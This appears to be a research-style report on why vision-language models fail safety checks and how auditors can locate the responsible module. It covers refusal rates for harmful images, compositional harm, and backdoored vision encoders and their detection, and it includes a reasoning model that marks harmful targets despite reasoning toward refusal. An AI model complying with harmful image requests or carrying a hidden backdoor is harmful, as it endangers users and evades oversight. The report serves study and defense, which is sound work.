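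Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, also found that refusals depend on a mechanism learned from text. In ten models, they identified an average of 88 neurons per model, and ablating them lowered refusals of harmful text by 9 to 33 points. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and ablating those had no consistent effect.

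They also measured refusals in several of the conditions above. In the last two columns of the table, the question was a neutral request for the steps of the activity shown, so the harmful content came only from the image.

| Model | Text only | Text and blank image | Harmful picture | Harmful text in picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
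| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Adding a blank image to a clearly harmful request has little effect on whether these newer models refuse. They refuse less often when a picture has to convey the harm, but much of that drop disappears when the picture contains written words. Visual tokens are present in both cases, so this favors the explanation that the models fail to recognize the harm. However, a photograph is usually less explicit than a sentence, so some of the answers may have been reasonable responses to an ambiguous picture.

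A model can also recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it marks an object in a picture. In one set of harmful requests, the written reasoning supported refusal in 64.5 percent of cases, but the model marked a target in over 99 percent.

### Why a blank image can make a model stricter

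In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models, five of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Adding a blank image made the model clearly stricter in 10 settings and clearly looser in 7. This suggests that visual tokens don't always push the backbone's vectors toward the "safe" side, because then a blank image should only reduce refusals.

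They used harmful requests and harmless ones that sound risky, which let them separate a model's willingness to refuse from its ability to tell the two apart:

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

separation d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher threshold means fewer refusals.

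One version of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 61.8 percent of harmful requests and 20.9 percent of harmless ones when they were presented as text alone. Adding a blank image lowered these rates to 29.3 and 4.8 percent. The threshold for refusal rose from 0.25 to 1.10, but the separation between harmful and harmless requests stayed at about 1.1. The model could therefore distinguish the two kinds as well as before, but it refused both less often. Qwen3-VL-2B changed in the other direction, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 40.0 to 74.1 percent.

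Li and colleagues concluded that refusal depends mainly on the text of a request, which Zhang, Feng and colleagues call incorrect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of requests. Both studies found that a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for harmful requests from about 97 to 98.5 percent. Only Zhang, Feng and colleagues used harmless requests that sound risky, and the model's refusal rate for those rose from 50.3 to 77.6 percent. The presence of an image can change whether this model refuses a borderline request, though the text seems to decide clear cases.

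The effect appears to arise late in the backbone's processing of the input. In 19 settings the image came after the request, so it could not change the vectors for the request's words, yet the threshold still moved clearly in 14. The researchers measured the average change that a blank image made to Qwen3-VL-8B's vector at the last input position. Adding this change raised refusals from 44 to 65 on 100 harmless text requests, and subtracting it lowered refusals from 81 to 64 when the same requests came with a blank image. Random changes of the same size had little effect.

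### Repairs at each module

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested repairs to the adapter and the encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their adapter repair, ReGap, adds a term to the caption training:

loss = caption loss + α × average of ‖v − t‖²

The average covers every pair of a visual token v and a word embedding t from the caption. The added term pulls visual tokens toward the embeddings of real words, and α keeps it from dominating. The encoder repair, RobustCLIP, is a version of CLIP trained to produce similar vectors for clean and manipulated pictures. The table gives the average share of harmful answers on seven tests.

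| | Standard encoder | RobustCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adapter training | 50.4% | 43.9% |
| ReGap | 44.8% | 33.6% |

The repairs lowered the rate by 5.6 and 6.5 points separately and by 16.8 points together, so 4.7 points of the improvement come from the interaction between them. Even with both repairs, the system's rate remained far above the 12.4 percent of its backbone, Vicuna, on text versions of the requests.

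Other repairs change the backbone's internal vectors while the system runs. Liu and colleagues shifted them back toward their values for text-only input, which reduced LLaVA-7B's unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 percent. The same method was much less effective in seven tests by Yang and colleagues, where it lowered the average only from 50.4 to 45.2 percent and made the results worse on three. *VLM-Guard* (2025) also corrects vectors while the system runs, using a safety direction taken from the backbone.

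Retraining the backbone has produced the largest safety gains, but it has sometimes made the model much less useful. When Lee and colleagues gave their multimodal Llama 2 additional safety training, harmful answers fell to 0.7 percent for both text and images, but the model refused 73.2 percent of harmless questions. Its average score on three general image tests fell from 64.3 to 42.3, mostly because its score on one of them, MME, dropped from 61.2 to 2.0. Averaging the safety-trained model's weights with those of a version trained for conversation brought the general score back to 61.7 and kept harmful answers below 1 percent on average.

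Lee and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage during multimodal training by freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals. The average rate of harmful answers fell only from 75.3 to 66.4 percent, and most of the improvement was on text. Protecting the backbone from forgetting was therefore not enough to make it refuse harmful pictures.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained their four open models to move harmful inputs with pictures across the existing refusal boundary. The average refusal rate rose to 99 percent, while general performance fell by less than 2 percent. But high refusal rates can be misleading. *Safety Mirage* reports that safety fine-tuning can teach a model to associate superficial wording with refusal, so the model may not have learned to recognize harm at all.

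### When the encoder has been tampered with

An encoder can contain a backdoor, like the one Shah and colleagues removed from an image classifier, and behave normally on every picture without the trigger. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) warns that any vision-language model using a compromised encoder inherits the backdoor. The model may then describe a picture with the trigger fluently but falsely, even though its adapter and backbone are clean.

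In this case the origin of the behavior is clear. If an auditor has a trusted copy of the original encoder, swapping it in should remove the behavior. The usual objection to encoder swaps, that a new encoder needs a new adapter, is weaker here because a well-hidden backdoor leaves the vectors for ordinary pictures almost unchanged.

Whether a backdoor in the encoder survives later training depends first on which modules the developers update. LLaVA's training keeps the encoder frozen, so the backdoor would remain unchanged. If developers update the encoder too, the backdoor might weaken. But clean pictures don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly penalize the encoder's response to it. Developers would therefore have to test each system to see whether the backdoor survived.

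Testing the encoder alone is difficult because many detection methods were designed for classifiers, which assign labels, while an encoder only produces vectors. Some methods for encoders also need the original training data, which users of a published encoder rarely have. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes a detector that needs only the encoder and the image being checked, and reports that the detector outperformed earlier methods, including on encoders from vision-language models. It checks images as they arrive, so it can flag a trigger in use but does not establish in advance that an encoder is clean. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) proposes a way to detect whether a pretrained vision-language model as a whole contains a backdoor.

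Testing only the finished system can miss the problem. If none of the test pictures contains the trigger, the answers will look normal. Even if some do contain it, the test may measure the wrong effect. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) studied manipulated pictures given to an intact system. A standard test, which counted only answers that matched the attacker's chosen phrase, would have shown an attack success rate of 0 percent, although every picture substantially corrupted the encoder's vectors.

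The same study also found a limit to testing the encoder. The encoder's vectors were about equally corrupted whether the rest of the system later amplified the corruption or suppressed it. The amplified and suppressed cases differed most after the adapter, so the study recommends a check between the adapter and the backbone. This seems sensible for tampered encoders too, but the experiment did not include one.

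### When every module is sound

Harm can also arise when no module has lost its training or been tampered with. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) describes compositional harm, in which an image and a prompt are each innocent alone but harmful together. In one example, a user with freezing hands asks for the warmest place to put them, and the image shows a fire. On a test of such combinations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered safely 26.3 percent of the time and LLaVA-1.5-7B 13.2 percent.

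The encoder may represent the fire accurately, and the backbone may give good advice about cold hands without a picture, so each module would pass its own tests. Replacing either the image or the prompt with a harmless alternative removes the danger. The harm therefore comes entirely from combining the two inputs, and any way of dividing it between them is a convention.

Only the backbone receives both the request and the content of the picture, so one could hold it responsible, but this doesn't show that it is at fault. To look for a fault, an auditor could give the original backbone the same request with a written description of the fire. If it also recommended the flames, the weakness would have existed before the modules were joined. If it warned the user, the auditor would still have to find out whether multimodal training had damaged that caution or the visual tokens had failed to trigger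 it.

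## What can an auditor establish with full weights, with an interface only, or with documents?

An auditor can give the original backbone a written description of the fire only if they can run that backbone. Many auditors of commercial systems have only an interface that accepts pictures and questions, and some have only the developer's documents. The table orders the main tests by the access they need. Its last column uses the four meanings of attribution from the first section: where information was lost, which part affects the output, which improvement would repair the failure, and where an ability originated.

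| Access | Test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Replace the picture with a blank one | Effect, but of the picture and not of a module |
| Interface | Give the same content as text and as an image | Repair, for everything before the written answer except the use of text |
| Interface | Ask with and without the subject's name | Repair, for recognition and recall |
| Weights | Compare a module with its published original | Origin |
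| Weights | Train probes at the boundaries | Loss |
| Weights | Copy vectors between runs | Effect |
| Weights and some training data | Retrain one module | Repair |
| Full training setup | Build every pairing of several encoders and backbones | Repair, including interactions |

### Tests through an interface

If a system gives the same wrong answer with a blank image as with the chart, the chart probably had no influence on that answer. The encoder may have missed the bars or the backbone may have ignored them, and this test can't tell which. A blank image can itself change a model's behavior, as the refusal experiments showed, so the auditor should also send the question with no image if the interface allows it.

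The auditor can learn more by typing the chart's values into the question. If the model then answers correctly, the fault lies in the encoder, the adapter or the way the backbone handles visual tokens. A wrong answer suggests that the backbone has trouble with the question itself, although a long list of numbers can also cause errors, as it did with the scatter plots. For facts about people and places, the auditor can run the same test by adding the name to the question, as in the Stonehenge example.

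A developer who provides only an interface may also run other software behind it, such as a program that extracts text from pictures, or may replace the model during the audit. Asking the same few questions at the start and end of the audit would reveal some replacements. The auditor should also ask each question several times, since many systems' answers are partly random.

### Checking that a module is unchanged

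With the weights, an auditor can check a developer's claim that a module stayed frozen. A model file stores the weights as named tables of numbers. For each table W, the auditor computes the relative change from the published original:

change = ‖W(system) − W(original)‖ / ‖W(original)‖

If the difference is zero for every table, the module has its original weights. Small differences everywhere may only mean that the developer stored the weights with fewer digits, so the auditor should round the original weights in the same way and compare again. If a language model has extra entries in its vocabulary, its table of word embeddings is longer, and the auditor can compare only the rows that both versions share.

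Even if the files match, the auditor has to compare the weights after the model loads. Some developers keep LoRA updates, which are compact changes to a model's weights, in a separate file that the software applies during loading. The software may also resize pictures or scale their colors differently from the original encoder's software, which would change the encoder's output even with identical weights. The auditor could detect this by running both versions on the same pictures and comparing the output vectors.

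The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, as the experiment that restored 1 percent of Llama 3.1's weights showed. To find out what a change did, the auditor has to run the changed module and the original on the same tasks. The auditor also needs the right original. Checking the weights would have shown Venhoff and colleagues that the chat version of Llama 2 was the wrong comparison for LLaVA-1.5.

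### Tests that need internal vectors or training

An auditor needs the weights and suitable pictures for boundary readouts and activation patching. *Did the needed information reach the language model?* explains how far to trust the readouts. Retraining a single module also requires training data, but the data doesn't have to be the developer's.

Crossed designs (see *What does replacing or removing one module show?*) need the most access, because the auditor must be able to repeat the developer's training with other modules. Developers are much better placed to run these experiments than outside auditors.

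### An invented audit of a chart reader

The numbers in this example are invented. A company sells an assistant that answers questions about bar charts. It built the assistant from a published encoder, which it claims to have kept frozen, and a published language model. The assistant gets 400 of 2,000 randomly chosen test questions wrong. The auditor has the weights and confirms that the encoder matches the published version, but finds that the language model does not.

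The auditor then sorts the errors with three tests, applying each one only to the errors that remain after the one before:

1. **Values as text.** The auditor replaces the chart with a correct list of its values. The assistant still gets 112 questions wrong but now answers the other 288 correctly.
2. **Encoder probe.** A probe trained on other charts tries to read the bar heights from the encoder's output. It fails on 72 of the 288.
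3. **Token probe.** A second probe tries to read the heights from the visual tokens. It fails on 54 of the remaining 216 and succeeds on 162.

| Result | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong even with the values as text | 112 | 28.0% |
| Heights not found in the encoder's output | 72 | 18.0% |
| Heights found there but not in the visual tokens | 54 | 13.5% |
| Heights found in the visual tokens, answer still wrong | 162 | 40.5% |

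With only an interface, the auditor could have separated the first row from the rest but could not have divided the other 288 errors.

The largest group makes up 40.5 percent of the errors, with a 95 percent confidence interval of

0.405 ± 1.96 × √(0.405 × 0.595 / 400) = 0.405 ± 0.048

or about 36 to 45 percent. The interval allows for chance in the choice of questions but not for mistakes by the probes. To estimate those, the auditor runs the probes on charts that the assistant read correctly. Where the encoder probe succeeds on these charts, the token probe still misses the heights 8 percent of the time, although the assistant must have had them unless it guessed. If the token probe misses equally often when the assistant is wrong, the 162 successes are 92 percent of the cases in which the heights were present. That makes about 176 cases, so about 14 of the 54 apparent losses at the adapter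 are probably the probe's own failures.

The order of the tests also affects the shares. The encoder probe fails on 30 of the first 112 errors. These questions need two repairs, and an auditor who had started with the encoder probe would have counted them in the second row, bringing its total to 102 errors.

The assistant still answers 112 questions incorrectly when it gets the values as text. The published language model may never have been able to answer them, or the company's joint training may have damaged its ability to do so. The assistant's backbone differs from the published model, so the auditor can't rule out damage immediately. The auditor therefore gives the published model the same text questions, and it answers 68 of the 112 correctly.

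This doesn't yet prove damage, because the auditor chose questions the assistant had failed, and even an equally good model with different weaknesses would get some of them right. So the auditor compares the two models on text versions of all 2,000 questions. The original is right and the assistant wrong on 80, while the reverse is true of only 15. Joint training evidently weakened this ability overall. The original also fails on the other 44 of the 112 questions, so the company can't attribute those failures to its own training.

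The cause of the 162 errors in the last row is less certain. The backbone may have failed to use height information that was usable, or the visual tokens may have encoded the heights too weakly for the backbone to use. The company could retrain the backbone alone and test it on new charts, but success would show only that this repair works, not which explanation was right.

### Records that make a failure reproducible

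An auditor with only documents cannot test any particular answer. Good records can still narrow down the cause, especially if somebody can rerun the system. *Debugging Machine Learning Pipelines* (Lourenço, Freire and Shasha, 2020) describes MLDebugger, a method for doing this.

The method describes each past run by its properties, such as input data, modules, program versions and parameter settings, and by whether it succeeded or failed. A possible cause is a combination of property values that appears in at least one failed run and in no successful one. MLDebugger then runs new combinations to try to disprove it. The cause is "definitive" if every combination of previously used values that includes it fails, and "minimal" if no smaller part of it is definitive.

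In the researchers' example, a run fails if it scores below 0.6. The history contains two successful runs with version 1.0 of a software library and one failed run, which used version 2.0 and a classification method called gradient boosting. MLDebugger first tests gradient boosting as the cause, but a new run of that method with version 1.0 scores 0.7. It then tests version 2.0 in two runs with other methods, which score 0.3 and 0.1. The program reports the library version as the definitive cause. That conclusion is slightly premature by the paper's definition, because two datasets and three methods allow six combinations with version 2.0 and the example covers only four.

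MLDebugger can find a cause only if the log records the relevant property. Lourenço and colleagues mention an industrial case in which the input data had changed from monthly to weekly figures. A log of software versions alone would not have included this change.

For a system like the chart reader, the log should hold:

- the exact version of each module, preferably with a checksum (a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does);
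- the original picture and the software and settings that resized and cropped it;
- the full question, including any hidden instructions, and the settings and random seed for generating the answer;
- the adapter's training data, training stages and random starting weights.

The first three items are enough to reproduce a wrong answer if the developer has kept the weights. The last is needed to find out why the adapter treats a picture as it does, because that may require retraining the adapter.

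An auditor also can't freely recombine all the past settings of a system with separate modules. Suppose a developer introduces a new encoder and new resizing software on the same day, and errors rise. The auditor can test the old encoder with the new software, but the new encoder will not work properly with the old adapter. Some of the combinations MLDebugger would try therefore require new training.

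### What EU law requires of suppliers and builders

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from the systems that firms build with them. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in education, employment or credit decisions. Most of the relevant duties apply to one of these two groups, so a system that reads charts for ordinary office work may fall outside the high-risk rules.

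| Who | Main duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of a general-purpose model | Document the model for authorities and for firms that build on it | Since 2 August 2025; by 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before then |
| Firm that substantially changes such a model | The same duties, limited to the change | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers | Agree in writing on information and technical access | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

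The dates for general-purpose models come from two European Commission documents, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and a notice, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notice also gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. The later dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules.

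**Suppliers of general-purpose models.** Under *Article 53* of the Act, a supplier must give firms that build on its model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Suppliers of open-source models with public weights are exempt from this duty and from preparing technical documentation for authorities, unless the model poses systemic risks. They must still publish a summary of the training data. An auditor may therefore have full access to an open model's vectors but little documentation, and the reverse for a closed model. Since July 2026, firms that build on a model have been able to report a supplier's breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

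Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, a firm that modifies a model counts as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much the original used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk.

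Few firms that attach an encoder to an existing language model are likely to reach a third of the computing used to train that model. If the language model took 10²⁴ operations to train, a firm that used 10²² on joint training would be at 1 percent. Yet the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Lee and colleagues severely weakened Llama 2's refusals by training it on LLaVA's data, a tiny amount next to its pretraining data.

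*Article 25* will require the builder of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the builder needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The publisher of an open language model would therefore need such an agreement, but the publisher of an open image encoder might not. The law firm DLA Piper's commentary, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), advises companies to cover logging, model updates, failure modes and audit rights in these contracts.

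A firm that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system, or turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, becomes its provider. The first provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation", unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use. It is unclear whether replacing an encoder would count as a substantial modification. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 report by the think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question.

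### Whether a supplier must open up its internal vectors

None of these provisions expressly requires a supplier to give a customer or a private auditor access to internal vectors. "Targeted technical access" could include them, but could also mean a test account on an ordinary interface. A customer who wants to train probes on a closed model should therefore negotiate for that access in advance.

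The European Commission itself has much stronger powers over general-purpose models. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can demand access to a model's weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs, which would allow both probing and activation patching. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations, but other auditors do not gain the same rights. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

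National authorities have narrower powers. *Article 74* entitles them to the documentation and datasets behind a high-risk system. They can obtain its source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have fallen short. Under Article 75, as published by SpringLex (2024), an authority that can't get the information it needs about a general-purpose model inside the system can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The AI Office can also order companies to provide access to their systems, but mainly where the same company or group developed both the model and the system. A firm that combines an encoder and a language model from unrelated suppliers will usually answer to a national authority instead.
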